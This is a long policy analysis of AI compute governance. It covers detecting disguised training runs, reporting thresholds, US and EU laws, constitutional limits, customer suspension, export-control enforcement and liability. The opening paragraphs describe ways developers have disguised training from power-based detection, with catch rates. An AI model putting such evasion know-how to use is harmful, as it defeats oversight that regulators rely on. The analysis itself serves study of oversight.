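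Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways to disguise training runs. They tested a detection program on each disguise after training it on the other three. The program caught at least 99% of the runs for three of the disguises. The fourth disguise mixed ordinary use of the model with brief updates to a small fraction of its parameters. The program caught 48% to 88% of those runs, and at least 98% once they added a rule that looked for the short dip in power during an update. The four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

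Only one of eight evasion strategies beat Kimpson and colleagues' detection method at the level of the whole facility. The operator varied the amount of work in each training step so much that up to 73% of five-minute recordings failed to reveal the training. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, this disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If that penalty held at the frontier, a job for 32,000 chips would need between 62,000 and 117,000, which would itself attract attention. It is unknown whether the penalty would hold, and a determined developer may find a disguise that needs less extra computing.

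Dividing the job among several providers is a more serious difficulty, because each provider's records accurately show only a smaller job. Communication between sites used to be the obstacle. If copies of a model had to exchange 600 gigabytes of updates every second, the link between two sites would have to carry 4,800 gigabits per second. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points to INTELLECT-1, which its developers trained over the internet with one exchange every 38 minutes. At that interval, the same 600 gigabytes averages about 2 gigabits per second, which a customer could pass off as a routine backup.

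INTELLECT-1 weakens the assumption that large training runs need one large cluster, but it had only 10 billion parameters, so it does not show that anyone could train a frontier model without one. Providers could look for regular exchanges with the same outside addresses, but according to the paper, detection would probably be difficult unless they share information. Egan and Heim also want each provider to check whether several of its own customers are really the same customer. *The Closing Window* considers harsher measures, including a memory limit for unmonitored clusters and having internet companies search for suspicious transfers. It acknowledges that lower size limits would make tracking more intrusive and that skilled opponents might evade the internet companies.

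### Where to set a reporting threshold

In 2023, no known model had taken as many as 10²⁶ operations to train. At the rate assumed above, the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would perform that many in about 40 hours. The threshold still excludes universities and nearly all ordinary businesses, but it no longer covers only exceptional projects.

*The Closing Window* argues that training thresholds work only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Better algorithms undermine the second condition by reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model. A government could respond by lowering the threshold to 10²⁴ operations, but a customer could reach that in 90 days with about 320 H100s. Providers would then have to question many companies doing nothing unusual.

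Training thresholds also miss computing used after training. A customer that ran a downloaded open model on 32,000 chips for 90 days would use 10²⁶ operations without training anything. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and use may become an unreliable basis for rules. Modern training already blurs that distinction, because developers have a model produce huge numbers of answers and then train it on the best ones.

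For compute providers, the better trigger is probably a customer's total use of computing, with a threshold that officials revise regularly. Egan and Heim proposed this trigger for customer checks. It covers computing used to run models as well as to train them.

### Who has to report

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Who must report or act |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Developers, owners of very large clusters and, for foreign customers, American cloud companies |
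| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Developers and cluster operators |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Developers |
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Developers |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Part of the rules on high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed to postpone | Makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers |
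| Cloud Security Act | Bill sent to a House committee in June 2026 | Nobody, but cloud companies could report voluntarily |

Besides its rule on models, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government the location and computing power of any cluster they had with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The requirement lapsed with the order.

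California's SB 1047 came closest to making compute providers responsible for frontier training at home. It used the same definition of a large cluster. Whenever a customer rented enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, which meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, the operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
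- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- check the information again before each further rental of that size;
- log the internet addresses that the customer used, and keep records for seven years;
- be able to shut down promptly all the computing with which the customer was training or running models.

The cluster definition had a gap. A site with 32,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, but its peak speed is 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16-bit precision and below the 10²⁰ threshold even at 8-bit, so its operator would have had none of these duties. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for a related reason, arguing that rules aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

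SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the duties on cluster operators. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act is similar but allows 72 hours for incident reports. Google has duties under such laws because it trains Gemini, and renting out chips does not add to them.

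In the EU AI Act, a model's "provider" is its developer, not the cloud company that owns the chips. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. About 3,200 H100s could perform that many operations in 90 days. The cloud company has no matching duty, though a developer may need the cloud company's usage records to work out the total.

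Article 25(4) imposes a narrow duty on companies that supply tools, services, components or processes for a "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes software for screening job applicants and some medical devices. The supplier and the system's maker must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. Most free and open-source components are exempt.

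Suppose a hospital supplier builds a diagnostic system on rented servers. Its contract with the cloud company might require the company to provide security certificates and logs. Article 25(4) does not mention computing power, so it is open to argument whether plain computing power counts as a "service" used in the system, and a careful provider would offer standard terms anyway. The article does not require the cloud company to monitor what the system does. It also does not cover a frontier model as such, because it applies to "high-risk" systems, which are defined by their use, and the most powerful general models fall under a separate category, "systemic risk".

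### The Cloud Security Act

The law may stop an American provider from reporting its suspicions about a customer to the government. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that store or process data for the public from voluntarily giving officials customers' content or records. The Act has exceptions, such as when someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but they would rarely cover a suspicious training run.

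The U.S. House of Representatives' *Cloud Security Act* (2026) would add an exception for notifications about certain foreign entities. Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican John Moolenaar introduced the bill on 30 June, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), providers could choose to tell the Commerce Department when they suspect customers linked to American adversaries of misusing their services.

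In the same announcement, Moolenaar says the bill "will require" cloud companies to verify their users. That description fits an earlier draft, dated 11 January, much better (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would have had the Commerce Department make American providers verify their foreign customers and tell the intelligence agencies about any use by entities associated with certain foreign states. It would also have banned customers from those states whom the department found to be using the service for malicious cyber activity.

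The June version is modest, but it could help with chips inside the United States. A Chinese company that rents 5,000 H100s in Virginia does not trigger the remote access rule, and its provider may have no way to report a suspicion about it without legal risk. The bill would remove that risk. But it would give the provider no commercial reason to report a paying customer, and officials would learn most from companies that were already the most careful. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

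### Constitutional objections to looking inside

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) argues that the US government can probably make providers report how much computing a customer uses, but would face serious constitutional challenges if it made them inspect the customer's data. Lu bases this distinction on two amendments.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. A private company can search its own systems, but if it does so mainly to help the government, a court may treat it as the government's agent. Lu compares compute providers with online platforms, which must report images of child sexual abuse that they discover. Several appeals courts have held that platforms searching for such images are not government agents, because the law requires them to report what they find but not to search. By the same reasoning, requiring compute providers to report training runs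 they already know about is fairly safe under the Fourth Amendment, but requiring them to scan customers' files for dangerous training risks making them government agents.

Privacy protection also depends on the kind of information. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no protected privacy in the telephone numbers they dial, because they reveal them to the telephone company. Chip-hours, payment details and internet addresses are similar business records. Lu argues that training data encrypted by the customer is different, because the customer has deliberately kept it from the provider. More recent Supreme Court decisions on mobile phones support her view, although the Court has not ruled on encrypted data in the cloud. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that encryption by itself cannot create a right to privacy.

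A provider might try to solve the problem by having customers consent in its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether that works. A federal court in California accepted Microsoft's terms as consent to a search of stored files in 2020, whereas an appeals court decided in 2010 that a customer kept his privacy in his emails even though his internet company had a right to access them. Lu doubts that the current terms of the large cloud companies, which promise customers control over their data, would be enough.

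Her other objection is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts usually allow rules that make a business disclose plain facts, as long as the burden is reasonable. The date and size of a training run are plain facts, but deciding whether a model could help with cyberattacks takes judgement, and a provider that cannot read its customer's data would have little basis for it. Lu also thinks that an order to build a "backdoor" into encrypted services would be compelled speech, since courts have treated some computer code as expression and the providers have publicly promised not to build one.

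The argument about facts and judgements is convincing, but the backdoor argument is weaker. Apple made it in 2016 when the FBI demanded software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way and no court settled the question. Courts also give less protection to code that only performs a function. Since 1994 a federal law has required telephone companies to build networks that police with legal authority can wiretap, although it generally does not require them to break encryption that customers apply themselves.

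Governments have other legal answers. They can get a warrant when they have evidence about a particular customer. A reporting law could let a provider contest a demand before complying, which the Supreme Court required in 2015 when it struck down a Los Angeles rule on police access to hotel registers. The Court has also held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's property in Mexico from American agents. A foreign company without a real presence in the United States might therefore have a weak claim, though this is less clear if its data is stored there. None of these answers would justify searching every customer's files.

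Technical methods could reduce the conflict. A chip might report how many operations it had performed, or a customer might use confidential computing to prove one fact about a training run without revealing the rest. Power meters also work without reading files, but some reveal more than others. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models. A meter on the whole building that takes two readings a second should reveal much less than a probe that takes ten million a second from one chip, so a regulator would do well to choose the slowest meter that works.

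Lu accepts that such restraint has a drawback, because the facts that are easiest to measure and least troublesome for privacy may not be the ones most closely related to risk.

### Suspending a customer

A provider's power to cut off service comes mainly from its contract with the customer. According to Lu, Amazon Web Services forbids illegal, fraudulent or seriously harmful use and reserves the right to investigate. Google Cloud has a similar policy. Google's standard terms normally give a customer 24 hours to correct a violation before suspension, except in emergencies. Amazon's terms allow it to suspend service as soon as it notifies the customer.

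Courts have been willing to enforce such terms. In January 2021 Amazon told the social network Parler that it was suspending its account over violent posts, and took the site offline about a day later. Parler said it was entitled to 30 days' notice. A federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore service, noting that the contract allowed immediate suspension.

Even when a contract lets a provider act quickly, the provider's response should depend on how strong its evidence is and how much harm a delay would do. If a classifier produces three false alarms for every correct one, an alert from it justifies calling the customer but not cutting off service.

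| What the provider knows | Sensible first step |
|---|---|
| Power patterns suggest a large training run that the customer has not mentioned | Ask for an explanation and keep the logs |
| The customer's explanation does not fit its chip-hours | Refuse further chips while someone senior reviews the case |
| A hospital reports an attack from one server, and the traffic logs agree | Isolate that server at once, then tell the customer |
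| The customer needs an export licence that it does not have | Stop the service that needs the licence, on legal advice |

Suspending a customer's account often harms people who did nothing to cause the suspension. A start-up may rent chips both to train models and to run software for 50 clinics. If the provider suspends the whole account over a suspicious training job, the clinics lose their software. The provider could instead stop only that job, leave the clinics' service running and preserve the data for the customer and investigators. This is harder when the provider cannot tell the customer's workloads apart, which is a practical reason to ask large customers to keep training and public services in separate accounts.

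An accident in May 2024 illustrates the damage that losing cloud service can cause. A configuration error at Google Cloud deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than half a million members lost online access for about a week. UniSuper, which was not at fault, recovered partly because it kept backups with another company.

Customers also need a way to contest a mistake. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers cloud companies as hosts, a provider that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms must normally give specific reasons and explain how to seek redress. The Act requires only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, to have an internal complaints system, so customers of a company that rents out servers may have no recourse except the courts. A provider could promise more in its contract, such as a decision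 within two days by someone not involved in the suspension. Few small customers could negotiate such a term, but a provider that suspends few accounts could offer it to everyone at little cost.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defence. The case concerned surveillance rather than frontier model training, but it is one of the clearest examples of how a large provider investigates a powerful customer whose data it has promised not to read.

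The information came from an investigation published on 6 August 2025 by the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Drawing on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with company and Israeli intelligence sources, the journalists reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 had stored recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Three months earlier, Microsoft had said that a review had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

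Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review. The reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages, but not the ministry's files. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and the company disabled the storage and AI subscriptions concerned. It continued to supply the ministry with other services, including cybersecurity.

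Smith credited the Guardian with information that Microsoft could not have obtained itself because of its promises to customers. Billing records had shown that someone was storing a great deal of data in the Netherlands, but people who knew about the project had to explain what the data was. A compute provider investigating a suspicious training run would be in a similar position. It would need a way for employees, customers' staff and outsiders to report what they knew, and some protection for those who did.

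The suspension did not affect the ministry's unrelated services, but it came seven weeks after the first article. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of that article, and that sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud.

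## Penalties for suppliers that break export rules

A supplier that ships or transfers a controlled chip without the required licence can face a civil case, a criminal case or both. BIS brings civil cases. For many breaches, including an unlicensed shipment to a restricted destination, it does not have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law or intended to. The Justice Department brings criminal cases and must prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which broadly means that it knew its conduct was unlawful.

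### The maximum penalties

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Compute Law Blog gives the exact fixed sum as $374,474. The fixed sum is the greater amount for transactions below about $187,000. Because the maximum applies to each violation, ten unlicensed sales of $20,000 each would expose the seller to penalties of up to about $3.7 million on goods worth $200,000.

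A criminal conviction can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The fine would hardly affect a large vendor, so the more serious threats are forfeiture of the proceeds for the company and prison for its managers.

BIS can also deny a company export privileges, which cuts it off from goods under US export control, or put a foreign company on the Entity List. Foreigners involved in evading the remote access rule risk Entity List designation and temporary export prohibitions.

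### An unlicensed sale worth $300 million

Suppose a server maker sells $300 million of AI servers to a Polish company with a parent in Shenzhen, and never applies for a licence. The civil maximum is:

2 × $300 million = $600 million

The penalty guidelines of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a starting penalty below the statutory maximum in most cases. The starting amount depends on whether the conduct was egregious and whether the company reported itself before the government found out.

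| Upper limit of the starting penalty | Government found out first | Company disclosed first |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious case | $600 million | $300 million |
| Other case | $300 million | $150 million |

BIS then adjusts the figure. A compliance programme that was working at the time of the violation, cooperation and prompt correction of the problem count in the seller's favour, while concealment and the involvement of senior managers count against it. If BIS started at $150 million and reduced that by a fifth for a good programme and full cooperation, the seller would pay $120 million.

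Two 2026 settlements fall in opposite corners of the table. According to BIS's *News and Updates*, Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, shipped machines worth about $126 million through its Korean subsidiary to a Chinese company on the Entity List. It paid about $252 million, which is twice their value and the legal maximum. It also agreed to several audits, and the compliance staff and senior executives responsible have left. The German company Bosch supplied Huawei with sensors and software worth $72.4 million, disclosed this itself and agreed to a penalty of $36.2 million, half the value of the goods. BIS suspended about $3.6 million of that penalty to reflect profits that Bosch surrendered to the Justice Department.

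Whether such penalties deter a seller depends on the odds of getting caught. A seller with a gross margin of 70% would make $210 million on the $300 million sale. If it cared only about money, even the full $600 million penalty wouldn't deter it unless it saw at least a 35% chance of having to pay. A vendor like Nvidia would gain less than $210 million from breaking the rules, because it could probably have sold the same scarce chips lawfully. A smuggler who charges a premium in China and then closes the company has little reason to fear a fine.

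### Ignored warnings and illegally exported chips

Where a duty depends on knowledge, BIS can use ignored warning signs to show that a supplier was aware of a high probability of a breach. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement with Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, as the first to rest on this part of the definition of knowledge. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary had supplied a military university under another organisation's name, and Cadence admitted to BIS that the subsidiary's employees had knowingly transferred the technology. Cadence paid BIS $95 million, pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and forfeited a further $45 million.

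A company can also break the law without exporting anything. Under General Prohibition 10 of the EAR, nobody may "finance, order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use" or service an item while knowing that someone has exported it illegally or is about to. The rule applies wherever the chip is, so it also covers companies outside the United States.

A Dutch data centre might buy 200 used H100s at half the usual price from a trader who will not say where they came from. If the chips left the United States without a required licence, BIS could argue that the price and the trader's silence made the buyer aware of a high probability of a breach. Buying the chips and running them would then be separate violations. A bank that financed the purchase with the same knowledge would also be at risk, as would an engineer who repaired the servers.

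Greenberg Traurig warns that landlords who only house a tenant's servers can also face penalties. The firm advises them to ask the tenant for each chip's classification and licence details, and to include a right to terminate in the lease. Signed assurances help, but Morgan Lewis notes that recent cases show they cannot outweigh other signs of a violation.

BIS said in May 2025 that certain advanced chips from Chinese designers had probably needed an American licence at some stage of design or production, so using them without authorisation could bring fines or prison. A compute provider that installs Huawei's Ascend chips to avoid American controls may therefore still break American law.

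BIS's guidance of May 2026 let genuine data-centre operators keep using the chips they had, but Hogan Lovells' *BIS’s new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* stresses that this protection lasts only until further notice. The guidance also directs companies to the procedure for voluntary disclosure. According to commentary on Mondaq, this may be a sign of tougher enforcement. An operator with doubts about its chips would do well to investigate now, since a disclosure earns little credit once BIS already has the facts.

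### Who has been pursued

| Case | Target | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Cadence | Vendor of design software | Guilty plea and $140 million in total, July 2025 |
| Applied Materials | Vendor of manufacturing equipment | Settled for $252 million, February 2026 |
| Bosch | Vendor of sensors and software | Settled for $36.2 million, June 2026 |
| Texas chip smuggling | A trading company, its owner and two others | Company and owner pleaded guilty; the others face allegations |
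| Georgia server case | Three individuals | Charged, March 2026 |
| Super Micro servers | Three individuals, not the company | Charged, March 2026 |
| TSMC | Foundry | Reported inquiry; no penalty announced |
| Megaspeed | Compute provider | Criminal investigation; no public charges |

None of the three large settlements concerned AI chips. In AI chip cases, prosecutors have mainly pursued individuals and intermediaries. In Texas, the company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling Nvidia chips. *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program* (Fang, 2026) describes the Georgia case, in which an Atlanta man allegedly ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million from a Californian supplier on behalf of a company in Thailand. Prosecutors say 600 of the servers contained restricted chips and that the plan was to send them on to China.

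The largest of these cases involves Super Micro, an American server maker. Federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the company, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The prosecutors allege that a company in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, and that the defendants used dummy servers to deceive inspectors. If that is true, the buyer's paperwork and an on-site audit both failed because people who understood the checks helped to defeat them.

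The inquiry into TSMC is different because TSMC may have been deceived. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip inside one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC had produced roughly $500 million of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and chips from those wafers reached Huawei. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, which is consistent with the rule of penalizing twice the transaction value. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei, and TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020. The rule that extends American controls to foreign-made chips for Huawei applies only if the supplier knew or had reason to know where the chips were going, so the case depends largely on what TSMC should have noticed about Sophgo's orders. BIS has since made such cases easier to bring by requiring foundries to presume that advanced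 chips are controlled.

### Megaspeed

US officials suspect Megaspeed, a compute provider in Singapore, of passing Nvidia chips on to China. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean officials and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

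A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Commerce stopped its Megaspeed inquiry after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (2026). Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) adds that, according to unnamed officials, Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and cited permission from the head of BIS. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". The joint statement confirms the transfer but does not mention the contact. Handing a case to the Justice Department is normal when a crime is suspected, so the transfer alone does not prove impropriety.

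Singapore has been investigating Megaspeed separately since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). Public Trust Tracker found no public American charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia has been found to have broken export law in the case.

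### The legal status of earlier deployments

The remote access rule has started a dispute over whether data centres acted legally when they served Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" on this point. Operators that must obtain a licence by February 2027 to keep serving such customers risk more than a refusal if their earlier service was unlawful, because their applications could give BIS evidence against them and the vendors that supplied the chips.

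Operators can point to BIS's 2009 and 2014 advisory opinions on cloud computing. As late as January 2026, Wise wrote that BIS did not consider cloud services to be exports. The House had just passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would make little sense if BIS already had the powers the bill would grant.

BIS has grounds to defend the new control, which it describes as "a logical extension of existing controls". Sellers have needed a licence since 2023 to supply chips to companies headquartered in China. BIS could also argue that a cluster bought for one Chinese tenant was really for that tenant, whoever owned the machines. Its 2009 opinion answered a single company's question about customers who stored data or ran "pre-determined programs", which is rather different from a laboratory renting thousands of chips to train its own models.

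The operators seem to have the better argument about ordinary rentals, because BIS's own advice supported them. Their position is weaker if the data centre was a front for its tenant or if the operator knew of a military use. But BIS may not need to win the argument, because it can refuse operators new chips without proving that they broke the law.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

Current and former employees often know about a diversion long before BIS does. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill the Senate passed unanimously on 20 May 2026, would pay them to report it. Fang explains that people whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting portal, keep informants' identities confidential and open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill would also bar employers from dismissing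 or otherwise punishing workers for reporting.

On a penalty as large as Applied Materials', a whistleblower's reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. That might persuade a sales manager to report violations, and it would also press companies to disclose them before their own staff did. The scheme would be less effective against a shell company with no money, because the reward depends on what the government collects.

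A House committee approved a matching bill in April, but the full House had not passed it by late May. Like the other pending bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Whether BIS can enforce the rules

The two departments describe their record as "extremely strong". In a joint statement, they count 17 defendants charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration and report that monetary penalties in export cases have risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration. The eighteen-fold increase is hard to reconcile with the known cases. Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch agreed to pay BIS about $383 million in total, but under President Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023. The statement does not give the method behind the comparison, which may use averages or leave some cases out.

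There is less evidence on BIS's staff and budget, and it is less encouraging. Congress gave BIS about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year, less than Applied Materials paid in a single penalty, and penalties go to the Treasury rather than to BIS. Fist and Grunewald reported in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) that BIS had one export control officer for all of South-East Asia and Australasia. The number of officers may have changed since then, but the region's data centre industry has also grown a great deal.

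Cases also take years. Applied Materials made its illegal shipments in 2021 and 2022 and settled in 2026. The delay is partly because evidence abroad is hard to gather, a problem more staff would only partly solve. But a company that smuggles chips can buy, sell and dissolve itself in a few months. BIS now also has to process licence applications for five more countries and for data centres with large Chinese customers. If Congress passes the whistleblower bill without adding investigators, meeting the 60-day deadline will take staff time away from that work.

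## Civil liability for harm done with a customer's AI

Export fines go to the government, so people harmed by a customer's use of AI have to sue for compensation. Suppose an attacker rents a server with eight H100s, loads an open-weight model and fine-tunes away its safeguards. On Tuesday, a clinic that has fought off the attacker emails the compute provider's abuse desk with the server's IP address and the clinic's traffic logs. Nobody reads the email. On Thursday night, the attacker uses the model to break into a hospital and encrypt its patient records. The hospital turns ambulances away, a patient dies during the longer journey, and the hospital spends $20 million on recovery.

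The attacker is liable for all of this but will probably never pay. Under current US law, the hospital and the patient's family would probably recover nothing from the chip vendor. The unread complaint gives them a better claim against the compute provider, but American courts have decided few similar cases and the victims could easily lose.

### Negligence

Negligence is mainly governed by state law, so the details vary. The family would have to prove that the provider owed the patient a duty of care, that it breached the duty, and that the breach caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

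Duty is the hardest of these to prove. American courts rarely require a company to protect strangers from someone else's crime unless it has a special relationship with the criminal or the victim, as a hotel has with its guests. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed no general duty to the victims of handgun crime, partly because the guns had been sold several times before the shootings. A chip vendor could make the same argument. In *Doe v. GTE* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled for a web host whose customer sold secretly filmed videos of college athletes in locker rooms. The court noted that the athletes had found no case requiring a service provider to protect third parties from its customers.

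The family's best answer is the rule on negligent entrustment. Someone who lends a car to a driver they know to be drunk can be liable for the crash. A compute provider is more like the car's owner than a gun maker is, because it controls the server throughout the rental and can switch it off. But the rule depends on what the owner knew, or had reason to know, about the particular user, and before Tuesday the provider had no reason to suspect the attacker.

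To decide whether a company breached its duty, courts often weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

B < P × L

Suppose one in ten complaints as detailed as the clinic's is correct, and an attack causes an average loss of $1 million. Ignoring such a complaint then has an expected cost of $100,000. Checking it might take an engineer an hour, at about $100, and isolating the server for a day would cost the provider 8 × $2 × 24 = $384 in rent. On these figures, the provider was plainly careless to ignore the complaint. The case for monitoring every customer is weaker. If monitoring cost $100 a year for each of 50,000 small customers and stopped two attacks a year, the provider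 would spend $5 million to prevent $2 million of losses.

The family must also show that the patient would have lived if the provider had acted. The provider would reply that an attacker who lost one server could have rented another within a day. The medical evidence may be weak too. In 2020 a woman died after a ransomware attack on Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to go to another city, but German prosecutors concluded that they could not prove the delay had killed her.

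Courts often hold that someone else's deliberate crime breaks the link between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. This defense is weaker when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. If a court decides that a cloud provider had a duty to act on reports of hacking, the provider can hardly escape liability by arguing that the hacking was someone else's crime. The defense would be much stronger for a chip vendor that had no warning about the attacker.

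Negligence law clearly compensates for a death. The hospital's $20 million is more doubtful, because many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The hospital would argue that encrypting its records damaged its property, but courts disagree on whether this counts as property damage.

How much the provider pays also depends on state law. Suppose a jury puts the family's loss at $5 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the attacker, 25% to the hospital for not installing a security update, and 15% to the provider. In states where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider owes $750,000. In states where defendants are jointly liable, the family can collect the whole $5 million from the provider, which can then try to recover part of it from the hospital.

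### Chips as components

Product liability can apply even when the maker took reasonable care, but the product must have been defective. Under the usual American rule, a component supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made that product defective.

The chip vendor has a defence to strict product liability because the H100s in the attacker's server worked as intended and the vendor had no part in the attacker's design. The cloud provider has another defence, because courts usually treat rented computing as a service rather than a product. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, lets victims sue hackers but expressly bars suits under the Act for negligent design or manufacture of hardware, software or firmware.

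Frontier developers, however, often buy more than standard servers. A vendor's engineers might spend a year designing a cluster's network for one developer and tuning its training software. That is substantial participation in the cluster, but a victim would have to connect that work to whatever made the model dangerous, and a faster network does not make a model more likely to attack hospitals. The vendor would be more exposed if its engineers had helped choose the training data or advised the developer to drop a safety filter. A supplier that builds what a customer specifies is normally not liable unless the specification is obviously dangerous.

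In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss claims against Google over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used chatbots made by Character Technologies. His mother alleged that Google had supplied computing power and played a substantial part in integrating its own AI models into the product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true. The claim that Google was liable as a component supplier rested on its alleged work on the models, which a company that only rents out chips does not do.

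Joint engineering increases a supplier's risk only when it includes work on the model. A vendor that publishes its own model, as Nvidia does with its Nemotron family, faces claims as that model's developer.

### When general service becomes culpable help

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for helping someone else commit a wrong. The main modern precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under a federal terrorism law. They said the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had not consciously and culpably taken part in the attack.

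The Court adapted a test from a 1983 case that held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a burglary. The partner had kept his accounts for years. The test requires that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a role in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly gave substantial help. Courts decide whether help was substantial by considering the nature of the act, the amount of help, how long it lasted, and the defendant's presence, state of mind and relationship with the wrongdoer. Strong evidence of knowledge can partly make up for weak evidence of help, and vice versa.

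Some of these factors favour the victims of the hospital attack more than they did the family in *Taamneh*. Nobody alleged that the nightclub attacker had planned his attack on Twitter, whereas the provider's server ran the model that broke into the hospital. But the relationship was at arm's length, and the provider did not intend to help. It is doubtful that the provider even knew about the attacker, since nobody read the clinic's email. The Court also said that failing to act rarely counts as aiding and abetting unless the defendant had an independent duty to act, and that a duty alone would not have been enough in *Taamneh*.

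In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to manufacturers. Mexico alleged that seven American gun makers had knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. The makers sold to dealers through distributors, and Mexico had not identified the dealers or shown that the makers knew who they were. The Court held that a company does not aid a crime merely by knowing that some unidentified buyers will misuse its goods, or by declining to police independent retailers. Chip vendors that sell through server makers and distributors are in much the same position.

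The Court contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy convicted in the 1940s of helping a doctor to distribute morphine illegally. An average doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, or 100 grains. Direct Sales sold this doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month:

5,000 × ½ × 12 = 30,000 grains a year, or 300 times as much

The pharmacy also gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, although the government had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were buying from it. A chip vendor would be doing something similar if officials told it that a distributor was smuggling and it responded by offering that distributor a larger discount.

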